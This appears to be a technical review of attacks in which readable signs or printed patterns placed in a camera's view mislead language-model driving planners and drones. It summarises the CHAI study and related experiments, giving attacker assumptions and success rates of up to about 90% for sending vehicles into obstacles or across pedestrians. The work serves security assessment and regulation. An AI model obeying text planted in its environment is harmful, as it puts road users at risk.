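# Securing language model driving planners against text placed in the environment

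## How driving models read text, and who can write it

A driving planner is the software that chooses where a vehicle goes next and how fast. Engineers first wrote its rules by hand and later trained it on recordings of human drivers. Since 2024, some carmakers have sold cars whose planners also use models trained on language. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes the same input but produces movements or a path to drive. A language-conditioned planner is one whose decisions pass through a VLM or VLA, or are shaped by one.

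Driving models can read, which helps them on roads full of signs. Reading also creates a security problem, because a camera picks up every word in view, whoever wrote it. Environmental text means all of that writing, official or not, including speed limit signs, shop fronts, stickers and handheld placards.

### Why a car has to read

Much of what governs a road cannot be determined from its geometry alone. A bus lane may be open to everyone after seven in the evening. A diversion may have started this morning, and a road worker may be holding a board that overrides the traffic light behind it. In a Waymo talk called *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke showed a VLM answering whether a car could park in a given spot on a Wednesday at 4pm (yes, for up to an hour).

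Other sensors and maps provide only limited help. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits lidar with precise geometry, radar with tracking velocity, and cameras with reading street signs. Lidar can therefore confirm that a board is standing in the road, but by Waymo's account the cameras read the words on it. Waymo also says its detailed maps free the onboard computer to work on whatever is new, such as a sudden detour or a temporary stop sign. The text that matters most is therefore often not yet on any map.

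### From camera frame to steering

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a language-conditioned planner in enough detail to follow one frame through it.

The vision encoder, a neural network that turns pictures into numbers, cuts an image into small patches, computes features for each and then merges neighbouring patches until each 28-by-28-pixel square is represented by one token. An image of 448 by 280 pixels therefore becomes 16 × 10 = 160 tokens. The encoder does not process text separately, so a sign's lettering ends up in the same tokens as its pole and the tree behind it. Cars often carry six to ten cameras, so the design also allows an encoder that needs only about 41 tokens per image. How much small print the tokens preserve presumably depends on which encoder the manufacturer installs.

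The tokens enter a shared representation, a common numerical format for pictures and words. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, a study of attacks on such systems, write the arrangement as a formula, which in words is:

output = language model (vision encoder (images), tokenizer (prompt))

The tokenizer converts typed text into a form the language model can process, and the vision encoder does the same for images. The system's operator supplies the prompt as text, and the language model combines it with whatever the cameras record.

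The sequence in Alpamayo-R1 consists of camera images, the car's recent motion, the reasoning and the path, in that order, and each part depends on everything before it. The input can also include navigation instructions or a user's commands as text. The language model writes the reasoning as a short explanation, called a "Chain of Causation", that links a driving decision to its observed causes. For the training examples, annotators chose the decision from a closed list (yield, change lane, stop at a control point and so on) and recorded only the causes relevant to it. The categories of cause included stop and yield signs, traffic lights and construction, so the model has learned, by design, to treat a sign as a reason to act.

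A second network, the action expert, produces the path. It starts from random noise and refines it into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one for each tenth of a second. Equations of motion then turn those pairs into positions on the road. A low-level controller typically smooths the path and drives the car along it. In Nvidia's road tests, the planner took 99 milliseconds from input to path.

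Text in view can affect that path either through the written explanation or by bypassing it. The second is possible in the Alpamayo design because, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes it, every layer of the action expert draws on the language model's stored state for the whole sequence, including the images. An engineer who reads the explanation afterwards may therefore not find everything in the picture that affected the car's path.

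### Three designs

Makers differ in how much they let the language model decide.

The most cautious design uses a VLM as an adviser while another planner drives. Waymo considers VLMs too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so a faster network handles the moment-to-moment driving and the VLM contributes what Waymo calls "hints". Some of this advice is close to a decision, although *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes advisory VLMs as passive because they reason about a scene without deciding what to do. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle, where a signal from the VLM can prompt the car to take another route or turn around even if the lanes are clear. Slides that Waymo presented in 2026 show the VLM passing semantics, rationales and text tokens to the component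 that generates driving actions.

Waymo also runs a separate safety layer that can veto or correct the planner's output. It checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Such a layer should catch a path that ends in a collision, but it could let through a pointless detour that breaks neither kind of rule.

Alpamayo uses a different design, in which the planner writes out its reasoning before it acts. In Nvidia's tests, the model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. It also left the road 35% less often in closed-loop simulation, where the model's decisions move the vehicle and change what it sees next. Nvidia also trained the model to make its actions match its explanations, and raised that consistency by 37%. This makes the car easier to understand, but it also makes a false statement in the explanation more likely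 to affect the steering. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that language models may invent facts about a scene, and recommends judging these planners by the paths they choose rather than by how plausible their explanations sound.

The remaining design goes from image to path without a written step. The Chinese carmaker XPENG takes this approach in its second-generation VLA, also known as VLA 2.0. In its launch announcement, XPENG (2025) said it had eliminated the "language translation" step between seeing and acting. *ColaVLA* (2025) describes a related design that keeps the reasoning but performs it on internal numerical states that nobody can read as sentences. Such models can still use language without the intermediate text. Monika, in *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*, describes a single model that integrates visual,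 linguistic and motion data. Only experiments can show whether a written sign has less influence over such a model.

### Which vehicles use them in late 2026

XPENG began sending its second-generation VLA to customers' cars in China in March 2026. In September it extended the system across its range, using a smaller "Lite" version in cars with less computing power, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). Volkswagen is the first outside customer, for the Chinese market. XPENG (2026) still classes the system as supervised, so a human driver is responsible for watching the road.

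XPENG says assisted driving accounted for more than half of the distance driven in the first month after release, according to 运营商财经网's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026). The company has tested the system in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July, opened it to public test drives in Paris in November, and aims to make its first European deliveries in the first half of 2027. In the same November announcement, XPENG described a larger architecture in which a separate reasoning layer sits above the VLA and passes goals down to it. If that layer works in language, XPENG's cars will soon no longer fit neatly in the "no intermediate text" category.

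Li Auto, another Chinese maker, has publicly moved from one design to another. In October 2024 it released an advisory system that paired a VLM with a faster driving network, and by March 2025 the system was running in more than 400,000 cars, the company reported in NVIDIA's *VLA* (2025), a summary of a conference talk. It then merged the two models into one VLA, with deliveries due from August 2025. In an interview in 42how's *LI Auto i8 Launches*, Lang Xianpeng, who led the work, said the new model runs about ten inferences a second, compared with about three for the old VLM. According to 42how, the older driving network had also had trouble using the VLM's output. In June 2026 Li Auto announced a successor, Mach VLA, with a new version due in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026).

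Waymo's cars carry paying passengers without a human driver, though they are not for sale. Waymo says their onboard software mirrors the architecture that includes the VLM. Nvidia's paper on Alpamayo reports road tests but no product.

Makers give very different accounts of what their models read for. Gasgoo's *Li Auto rolls out ‘end-to-end + VLM’ smart driving system via OTA* (2024) lists bus lanes, lanes whose use changes, and construction zones. Li Auto still promotes its handling of roadworks. The blogger 元气补给占 (2026), in *理想广州直播OTA 9.2辅助驾驶 复杂路口施工改道实测*, posted clips from a Li Auto livestream in Guangzhou that featured a construction diversion. Waymo mentions street signs and a police officer's hand signals at a crash. XPENG's announcements of November 2025 and March 2026 mention hand gestures, traffic lights, accident scenes and potholes, but not signs, so a regulator would have to ask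 the company whether its cars act on the words on a temporary board.

### Information and instruction

Roadside text can be information about the world or an instruction to the vehicle. A street name is information, and so is a bridge's height limit, which the planner can combine with the map and the size of the car. The appropriate response to an instruction is to comply, so it matters who gives it.

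Cars have legitimate sources of instructions, such as the navigation system, which supplies a route. With Li Auto's VLA, a passenger can say "pull over" or "speed up" and the car will do it. EMMA, a Waymo research model that Vanhoucke presented, receives commands such as "turn left" from a route planner and outputs a path. Developers want these models to act on sentences, but only those from legitimate sources.

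A driving model cannot take instructions only from those channels and treat all writing in the camera image as information. A stop sign, for example, is an order that appears only in the image, and the law requires the car to obey it.

A "road closed" board is hard for a planner to handle because it states a fact but is meant to keep traffic out. If the planner treats the board purely as information, it weighs it against everything else. When the map shows a through road and lidar shows clear tarmac, they outweigh the board and the car drives on, perhaps towards a trench around the bend. If the planner treats the board as an order instead, anyone with a board can turn the car around.

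Better fact-checking cannot catch every false closure board, because an official closure depends partly on authority. When a highway authority closes a road, the road is closed even if the surface is perfect, so the scene may neither contradict a false board nor confirm a true one. They differ in who put the board up and with what right, which a photograph does not record. Human drivers guess from cones, barriers and work crews. They usually guess correctly, but a fake board would fool some of them too.

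Training can also push a model towards compliance. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* gives an example of vague labelling from an older driving dataset, a caption about a construction worker at the side of the road that ends "Please follow his instructions". The advice is sensible, but a model that absorbs it learns to defer to people who look official.

### The attacker, and three kinds of attack

The relevant attacker is a stranger who has no access to the vehicle, its software or its network, and can only place writing where a camera will see it. This excludes thieves with laptops, dishonest employees and anyone who tampers with the sensors. The attack also fits awkwardly under UN Regulation No. 155, the international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, because nobody breaks into a system.

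Burbano and colleagues assume nearly the same attacker. Their attacker can show a printed sign or a removable display and take it away afterwards, but cannot touch the vehicle or alter the camera feed. They also assume that the attacker can test inputs on the target model beforehand, seeing its outputs but not its inner workings, and knows the standing instructions its maker gave it, perhaps from product documents or a leak. An organised group might have both advantages but a teenager with a marker pen would not, so success rates from experiments of this kind describe a prepared attacker.

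Three attacks that use text or signs to mislead a planner are easy to confuse. A typographic attack uses text to make a model misjudge what an image shows, as when a label on an object leads the model to name the wrong object. Environmental prompt injection is text in the environment that a model obeys as an instruction, although its writer has no authority over the vehicle. The model may describe the scene correctly and still obey the text. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the university's account of the CHAI work, calls this "environmental indirect prompt injection" and traces the idea to chatbots, where carefully chosen text can override a model's intended instructions. The third attack, an adversarial sign, doesn't require a language model. It uses a traffic sign that someone has altered so that a machine misreads it while people still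 read it correctly.

These categories overlap, and Burbano and colleagues count typographic attacks as one class of indirect prompt injection. A fake "road closed" board could be either. The model may have wrongly classified the road as closed, or it may have followed an instruction from someone with no authority to give it. The car turns around in both cases, so recording only its movements doesn't show which happened.

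### Who checks the car before sale

The European Union and Japan use type approval, in which a public authority certifies a vehicle type before cars of that type go on sale. A body called a technical service tests and assesses the vehicle for the authority, which bases its decision on the findings.

The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicles meet the safety standards and sells them without prior approval. The regulator can test cars already on the market and order a recall if they fall short.

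In February 2026, XPENG demonstrated its XNGP driver assistance system on the road to officials from both systems, at a meeting of a United Nations working group on automated driving in Shanghai. The delegates came from Canada, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States (Leggett, 2026, *Xpeng outlines AI-powered VLA 2.0 intelligent driving architecture*). XPENG had not yet released its second-generation VLA. If it keeps to its plan for delivering that model in Europe, authorities there have only months to decide what evidence to ask for.

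## Experiments with readable signs placed in a planner's view

Typographic attacks are older than language-conditioned planners. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, Goh and colleagues first described them in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. SCAM, a later benchmark, tested 99 vision-language models on pictures containing misleading text and found an average accuracy drop of 26%. It also found that text added to a photograph by computer misleads models in much the same way as real handwriting. This matters because most later experiments add the text by computer.

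*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes the work that followed. Cheng and colleagues showed that text in an image can redirect a model's reasoning, and Qraitem and colleagues had models write the misleading text. SceneTAP, a 2025 method, produced text that suited its surroundings and still worked in physical scenes. In most of this work, researchers asked a model about a picture, and a successful attack produced a wrong answer. In CHAI, which a team from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University published in October 2025 and revised in 2026, the model's answers were commands to a vehicle.

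### What the CHAI team tested

Burbano and colleagues used two off-the-shelf, general-purpose models from 2024. GPT-4o is a proprietary OpenAI model, and InternVL2.5 8B is a smaller one that anyone can download and run.

For the driving test, the team turned each model into a planner with DriveLM, a published method. The model receives six photographs taken from the car, three facing forwards and three backwards. It answers a series of questions about what is in the scene, what is moving, where each object will go next and which actions could cause a collision. Finally, it picks a high-level action such as braking or turning left. The photographs came from nuScenes, a public dataset that a prototype vehicle recorded in city traffic. The researchers chose scenes in which a wrong command could send the car into a pedestrian or another vehicle, and added the signs by computer.

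A real attacker cannot know exactly which frame the car's camera will capture, so each sign had to work on several images. The team developed its signs on one set of images and tested them on a held-out set. It did the same for two drone tasks, choosing a rooftop for an emergency landing and finding a particular police car. The sets are small, with just over one hundred images in total.

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. The team also measured how often the model gave that output with no sign present. This baseline matters because these models can answer the same question differently across runs, and sometimes choose the action the attacker wanted even without a sign.

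The small robotic car had a front camera and faced a second robotic vehicle parked in its path, so the right command was to stop. The researchers printed signs on paper and put them on or beside the parked vehicle. The table gives the results of Burbano and colleagues, rounded to whole numbers.

| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving photographs, held out | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
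| Driving photographs, held out | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the vehicle ahead | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 42% |
| Drone choosing a rooftop, held out | GPT-4o | 0% | 71% |
| Drone choosing a rooftop, held out | InternVL2.5 | 22% | 52% |
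| Drone looking for a police car, held out | GPT-4o | 0% | 91% |
| Drone looking for a police car, held out | InternVL2.5 | 15% | 67% |

The GPT-4o results are unlikely to be due to chance. On the driving photographs, the sign changed the rate by eighty percentage points, while the reported spread is about five points either way.

InternVL's driving result is much weaker. It chose the attacker's action 18 points more often with the sign, but the reported spreads are 16 points without the sign and 15 with it, so the ranges overlap. InternVL also chose that action in a third of trials without the sign, which suggests it was already a poor planner. Its results on the robotic car are clearer, though they still vary a lot.

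The team also applied a rain filter to the drone images. GPT-4o's rate fell from 91% to 80% in the police-car task and stayed the same in the landing task, while InternVL's rose by about ten points in both. Rain is unlikely to make a sign more persuasive, so the increase probably shows how much these rates can vary on small sets of images.

Only one CHAI test used the model's decisions to control a whole simulated journey and counted how each one ended. In a virtual city, a drone had to land on one of two neighbouring roofs, one clear and the other covered in debris. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs, even though its height, its viewing angle and the light kept changing. The result shows that a sign can still mislead the model while the drone is moving. However, the drone makes essentially one decision, whereas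 a car replans many times on its way to a junction. A single wrong answer may therefore do no harm in a car, but a sign that stays in view can cause the same wrong answer repeatedly.

### How much preparation the attacker needed

Burbano and colleagues compared three levels of effort in preparing an attack meant to make the car proceed when it should not. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 58% of trials at the lowest level, 66% at the middle level and 84% at the highest. InternVL did so in 43%, 51% and 55% of trials.

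Most of the effect on GPT-4o therefore did not require full effort. Even the lowest level involved some preparation, though, so 58% is not an estimate for a passer-by with an improvised placard. The only evidence on improvised signs is a few examples. In two of them, somebody held up a plain sign at a crossing and GPT-4o still stopped for the pedestrians, but it did not stop after a small change to one of those signs.

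Nobody can yet explain why such a small change matters. Cardenas, one of the two professors who led the work, told UC Santa Cruz that the model is "a black box that sometimes gives one answer" and sometimes another. This unpredictability complicates testing a car with a fixed set of signs.

The team also compared CHAI with SceneTAP on the images the team had used to develop CHAI's signs. With GPT-4o as the driving planner, the success rate was 6% without a sign, 56% with SceneTAP and 82% with CHAI. With InternVL, the corresponding rates were 29%, 48% and 55%. These driving figures are the same in both versions of the paper, but some drone figures changed. The largest change was in SceneTAP's rate against InternVL in the police-car task, which fell from 82.5% in the 2025 version to 42.5% in the revision.

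The comparison probably overstates CHAI's advantage over SceneTAP. Burbano and colleagues adapted SceneTAP to their tasks themselves, and its designers had built it to change what a model reports seeing, not what a vehicle does. For a carmaker, the more worrying result is that SceneTAP still raised GPT-4o's rate from 6% to 56%.

### What the model wrote before it obeyed

The models explained their decisions in text, and some explanations are strange. In one robotic-car trial, GPT-4o correctly described the vehicle ahead and the sign mounted on it. It then wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but told the car to proceed anyway because it read the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward".

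Results on the driving photographs were similar. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, GPT-4o at first chose to brake. After the researchers added a sign, it chose to turn left across the pedestrians' path, citing the traffic signal and road markings, even though its answers still identified the pedestrians and other vehicles. In another scene, GPT-4o recognised a genuine stop sign and recommended stopping, then switched to a left turn when the researchers added their own sign nearby. Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also redirected it in single examples, so bystanders might not be able to read a sign that changes a car's behaviour.

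These explanations do not clearly separate information from instructions. In the robotic-car example, the model treated an instruction to go as evidence that going was safe. That inference is sometimes reasonable, for instance when a road worker waves a car through. In this case, however, the model had already written down evidence that going was unsafe, and it gave that evidence less weight than a sign on a sheet of paper.

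In their conference slides, Burbano and colleagues conclude that these models "prioritize textual cues over safety considerations". The success rates support this for GPT-4o. The model's explanations support it less firmly, because the paper includes only a handful and doesn't count how often the model detected the danger before following the sign. The examples do rule out the simplest account of the failure, at least in those trials, which is that the sign stopped the model from detecting the hazard.

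### Weak points in the design

For the drone tasks, people marked the correct answers by hand. For the driving photographs, the researchers ran DriveLM eleven times on each unaltered scene and took its most common answer as the correct one. The 82% therefore measures how often a sign replaced the model's usual decision with the attacker's, and nobody checked independently that the usual decision was safe. If that decision was dangerous, a sign that led to a safer one would still count as a successful attack. The choice of scenes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

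The 82% figure also combines trials in which the attacker wanted the car to proceed, turn or stop. An unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than driving into a crossing, but combining the trials doesn't seem to hide much, since the rate for making the car proceed was just as high.

A more serious gap is the lack of a neutral sign. For the robotic-car baseline, the researchers removed the objects that carried their signs, so the two conditions differed both in wording and in whether a sign was present. A sign with irrelevant words would have separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the sign's presence.

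The later *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) includes a case study of attacks on driving agents in which meaningless strings of characters did more damage than meaningful words. It concludes that the attack worked mainly by visual distraction. If that were also true of CHAI, the problem would be visual clutter rather than cars obeying text written by strangers.

Distraction probably does not fully explain these results. It can easily make an answer worse, but it does not readily explain why the model gives the particular command on the sign. On the driving photographs, the model had several actions to choose from and usually picked the attacker's. The plain signs that failed at the crossing also show that writing alone was not enough. In the rooftop task, Burbano and colleagues tested a conventional adversarial patch, a computed pattern with no words. It succeeded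 in 10% of trials when it covered 5.5% of the image and in 40% when it covered 64%, but the comparison is loose because they ran it on a third model, LLaVA. On the robotic car, where the choice was mostly between stopping and continuing, distraction could account for more of the effect, and only a test with a neutral sign would show how much.

The robotic-car rates also describe something milder than crashes, because the 88% and 93% are shares of wrong commands. The paper defines success as the car moving forward and hitting the vehicle ahead, but the researchers measured it by taking photographs from the robot's position, with different arrangements of the obstacle, sign and lighting, and recording the model's command for each. UC Santa Cruz says the car drove itself through the corridors of an engineering building and that the team misled it into crashing, so the effect was not confined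 to still pictures, but the percentages don't come from those drives. The university's summary also gives "81.8% success on driverless cars" for a test that used photographs.

Every driving result in CHAI measures only the model's output. In a production car, a safety layer could still block a command to drive into a stationary vehicle.

### A second test with printed signs

In January 2026 another group, Ling, Hu and colleagues, reported similar effects in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They assume a weaker attacker than CHAI's, closer to a stranger at the roadside, who cannot test anything on the target system and doesn't know what its user has asked it to do. The attacker prepares on other models and then leaves a sign in the environment.

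Ling and colleagues tested ten 2024-generation models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in simulators of a city and of building interiors. The models answered questions about a scene, planned tasks and chose directions to a destination. In the city navigation task, the sign succeeded in at least 73% of trials against eight of the ten models, and in 98% against six. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Haiku at 31% and the smaller of two Llama models at 44%. They suggest that the sign succeeded less often against Haiku because Haiku was worse at reading text in images.

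They then used six of the models to control a small ground vehicle. The vehicle sent its camera images to a server, where the model chose from a short list of actions such as stopping, turning or moving forward. Success rates ranged from 80% to 98%, and from 55% to 97% in the dark at nine in the evening.

Distance and angle greatly affected how often the sign worked. At one metre it worked in 81% to 99% of trials, depending on the model, and at five metres in 5% to 36%. Viewed from 60 degrees to the side, it worked in 3% to 31%. Ling and colleagues call the attack "highly robust" to changes of viewpoint in the real world, which fits their results at 20 degrees but not at 60. The distances do not transfer directly to a road, where vehicles, cameras and signs are all bigger, but the results show that a success rate means little without the distance and angle at which it was measured.

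The language of the signs also mattered, but much more for GPT-4 Turbo than for GPT-4o. GPT-4o followed signs in Chinese, French and Spanish 87% or 88% of the time, compared with 95% for English signs. GPT-4 Turbo's rate fell from 98% for English signs to between 19% and 24% for the other languages. An authority in a country whose road signs are not in English could not assume that results from English signs apply there.

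The scoring is looser than CHAI's. Ling and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the model's reply contained a chosen target word. A reply that quoted the sign to reject it could therefore count as a success, although this is less likely when the model has to pick from a fixed list of actions. The results tables also have no column for runs without a sign, so the rates include any stops a navigation model would have made anyway. Such baselines can be high; InternVL's was 33% in the CHAI driving test. Ling and colleagues also note that they ran their physical tests in relatively controlled surroundings.

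### Reading the text and obeying it

Burbano and colleagues think their signs transferred better to new images with GPT-4o than with InternVL because GPT-4o reads text better. Together with the result for Haiku, this suggests that models that read better are easier to mislead.

An April 2026 study tested part of that idea directly. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, asked whether an attack works when the model's picture of a sentence resembles the typed sentence. They used embedding models, which convert either text or an image into a long list of numbers, so that items with similar content get similar lists. For each request they computed

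distance = length of (image list ÷ its own length − text list ÷ its own length)

where each list is treated as an arrow in space. The distance is 0 when the two arrows point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The Cisco team rendered 1,000 harmful requests from a public benchmark as black text on a white image, each at twelve font sizes. It gave the images to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B and asked each model to follow the instructions in the picture. Success rose as the distance fell, with correlations from −0.71 to −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

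The correlations are strong, but they rest on twelve averages, one for each font size, and depend heavily on the smallest sizes. At 6 pixels the models could hardly read the text and success was low. By about 12 pixels success had levelled off for all four models, while the distance kept shrinking. The distance therefore seems to reflect whether a model can read the text, and is much less useful for predicting whether it will comply once it can. Tests with blurred and rotated images support this. Moderate blur increased the distance slightly more than a 30-degree tilt did, yet Mistral complied with 74% of the blurred requests and only 38% of the tilted ones.

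A more informative comparison for judging obedience, from the same study, set requests given as typed text against the same requests given as pictures. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the typed requests but at most 8% of the pictured ones. Claude complied with 47% and 22%. Mistral and Qwen complied at nearly the same rate in both formats. The same words can therefore be less effective in an image than in a prompt, and the size of the difference depends on the model.

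GPT-4o's 8% here is consistent with its 82% on CHAI's driving photographs, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and the requests here were openly harmful. A sign that tells a car to turn left looks harmless until one notices the pedestrians. Balakrishnan and colleagues' numbers also cannot serve as estimates for a car, because they tested no road scenes, switched off the providers' guardrails for the three proprietary models, and counted a reply as a success if it contained any useful information, even with warnings attached.

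### Newer models

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repetition on newer models. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, as agents that edit images or handle household objects. Each agent had an explicit instruction from its user, and the researchers overlaid the image with plain text that conflicted with that instruction. Some of the text was misleading, and some was helpful, such as a warning that an appliance was out of order.

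Most of the models could read the text, but most ignored it. With no defence in place, GPT-5 never followed misleading text, while GPT-4o followed it in 8% of cases and Gemini in 5.5%. More elaborate text raised GPT-4o's average to 29% in the image-editing task. These rates are far below CHAI's. However, GPT-5 also followed helpful text in fewer than 4% of cases, while GPT-4o followed it in 65%. Ignoring nearly all writing protects an agent from false signs but also makes it miss real ones, which is the objection Burbano and colleagues raise to filtering text out of the image.

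Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what each one tested. In CHAI, the model had to decide what the vehicle should do, and the sign competed only with the rest of the scene. In the newer study, the sign competed with a direct order from the user. Chang and colleagues argue that CHAI mainly shows a model misjudging a scene, while their own design shows whether it obeys the user or the sign. A car faces both situations because it has to follow a route and judge the scene around it.

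Their evidence on vehicles is thin, with only a single example of each failure. In one edited street scene, an agent instructed to drive ahead turned right, following the text on a roadside advertisement. In another, an agent continued past a "road closed" sign. They also repeated CHAI's rooftop test on a Qwen model, which chose the occupied roof. GPT-5's low rate is therefore a reason to rerun the CHAI driving test on current models, but it does not show that they would pass.

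Testing newer general-purpose models would still not show how planners trained for driving respond to these signs, which matters more for cars on sale. Burbano and colleagues gave GPT-4o and InternVL a list of questions and no extra training, whereas carmakers train their planners on large amounts of driving data. The CHAI paper argues that such training can improve performance without removing this kind of weakness, but the team did not test this.

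## Experiments on models trained for driving

Burbano and colleagues tested chatbots, so their results may not apply to planners trained on driving data, which might have learned to ignore irrelevant text.

Four studies come closer to testing that objection, though none shows a readable sign to a model trained for driving. Two come from a team at Clemson University and use printed patterns that contain no words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) compares three driving models. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a pattern made for one of those models also misleads the others. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) corrupts the typed prompt and leaves the camera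 images unchanged. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* uses readable text in road scenes, but on general-purpose models.

| Study | Models | Input changed | Closed-loop? | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues, patch comparison | Dolphins, OmniDrive, LeapVAD | Wordless pattern at the roadside | Described as such, but scored frame by frame | Share of frames with unsafe advice |
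| Fernandez and colleagues, transfer study | The same three | Wordless pattern made for another model | No, recorded simulator runs | Share of frames with unsafe advice |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 | Typed prompt | Yes for 50 clips, no for 195 samples | Extra deviation from the path, changed reasoning |
| *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks* | Kimi-VL, Qwen3-VL, Gemma3 | Readable text in the scene | No, single images | Response time compared with the same scene without the text |

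### What driving training changes

Driving data could teach a model which objects matter and which it can ignore. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 7,285 questions about real street scenes. They sorted the objects in each scene into those that were affecting the car (such as a green light), those that soon could (such as a pedestrian at the kerb) and those with no plausible influence (such as a parked van).

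In four cases, the researchers could compare a driving model with a general-purpose model built on the same language model. The driving model scored lower every time, by between 2 and 34 percentage points. The largest gap was for Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of Nvidia's planner, which scored 37% while its general-purpose counterpart scored 71%. Some of that gap may come from answer formatting, because the researchers marked any answer their software could not parse as wrong.

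In the same benchmark, the ten driving models were on average 7 points better at recognising real causes than at dismissing conspicuous but irrelevant objects. The three general-purpose models were better at dismissing irrelevant objects, by about the same margin. A false sign is a conspicuous object that should have no influence, so this result gives carmakers little reason to assume that training on driving data solves the problem. However, the benchmark did not add misleading writing to any scene.

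### Patterns without words

Fernandez and colleagues put computed patterns on advertising panels in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, the car approached a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walked across, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend accelerating. In the other, the car was travelling at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend turning towards it.

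With the pattern, Dolphins gave the unsafe advice in 76% of frames, LeapVAD in 75% and OmniDrive in 74%. Without it, the rates were 4% to 6%. The longest unbroken run of unsafe advice averaged six to eight frames at half-second intervals, so requiring a few consecutive frames to agree would not have filtered it out. The study does not count crashes or show what a car would have done with the advice.

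The patterns seem to have worked differently from CHAI's signs, which GPT-4o sometimes followed even after describing a hazard correctly. When the patterns were present, the models often stopped mentioning the hazard. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the pattern and 21% with it, OmniDrive in 90% and 35%, and LeapVAD in 95% and 48%.

Missing the pedestrian cannot explain every failure, though. LeapVAD recommended accelerating in 68% of crossing frames and mentioned the pedestrian in 48%, so it must have done both in at least 16%. This figure is approximate because the researchers identified mentions by searching the descriptions for keywords, which would have counted phrases such as "no pedestrian".

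The transfer study matters because a stranger at the roadside will rarely know which model a passing car uses. Each pattern succeeded in 72% to 86% of frames on the model it was made for, and in 58% to 74% on the other two models. Each combination of pattern and model had five runs per scenario, with 8 to 12 frames from each run, so each rate is based on about 40 to 60 frames. The baseline runs had no pattern, so the study does not show how the models would react to an ordinary advertisement.

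Fernandez and colleagues also summarise the results as a ratio:

transfer rate = success on the other model ÷ success on the model the pattern was made for

The reported rates range from 0.73 to 0.92, but two of them do not match the formula. At the crossing, the pattern made for LeapVAD succeeded in 71.7% of frames on LeapVAD and 72.1% on OmniDrive. That gives a rate of 1.01, but the paper lists 0.85. The highway rate for the same pair does not match the formula either.

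The corrected figures strengthen the finding that patterns transfer between models, but weaken the team's explanation that they transfer best between models with similar vision encoders. The team groups LeapVAD with Dolphins on that basis, yet the LeapVAD pattern did better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins, where it succeeded in 65% of crossing frames.

The study attributes 77% to 82% of the models' weakness to the vision encoder. If that is right, the patterns mainly corrupt the model's perception, whereas a readable sign works when the model reads the letters correctly but gives them too much weight. A carmaker could therefore fix either weakness and still have the other. The pattern studies do show that driving training alone does not protect a model's advice from an object that a stranger can put beside the road.

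### Errors in the typed prompt

Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested two versions of the Nvidia planner that writes its reasoning before choosing a path. Alpamayo 1 is the released form of Alpamayo-R1. Alpamayo 1.5 adds reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and error by rewarding good results. The researchers added spelling mistakes, scrambled words and odd capitals to the prompt, similar to errors that poor speech recognition might produce. A stranger with a sign cannot change the prompt, so the results apply to text in the environment only by analogy.

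In the closed-loop test, the prompt received one random corruption at each step, with no selection for the most damaging ones. The attack on the path succeeded in 72% of the 50 clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. An attack counted as successful if the car strayed further from the recorded route for a sustained period than it had with a clean prompt, whether or not it crashed. Alpamayo 1 had about three or four more collisions in the successful attacks than in the same clips with a clean prompt. The effect on Alpamayo 1.5 is harder to judge because it often left the road even with a clean prompt.

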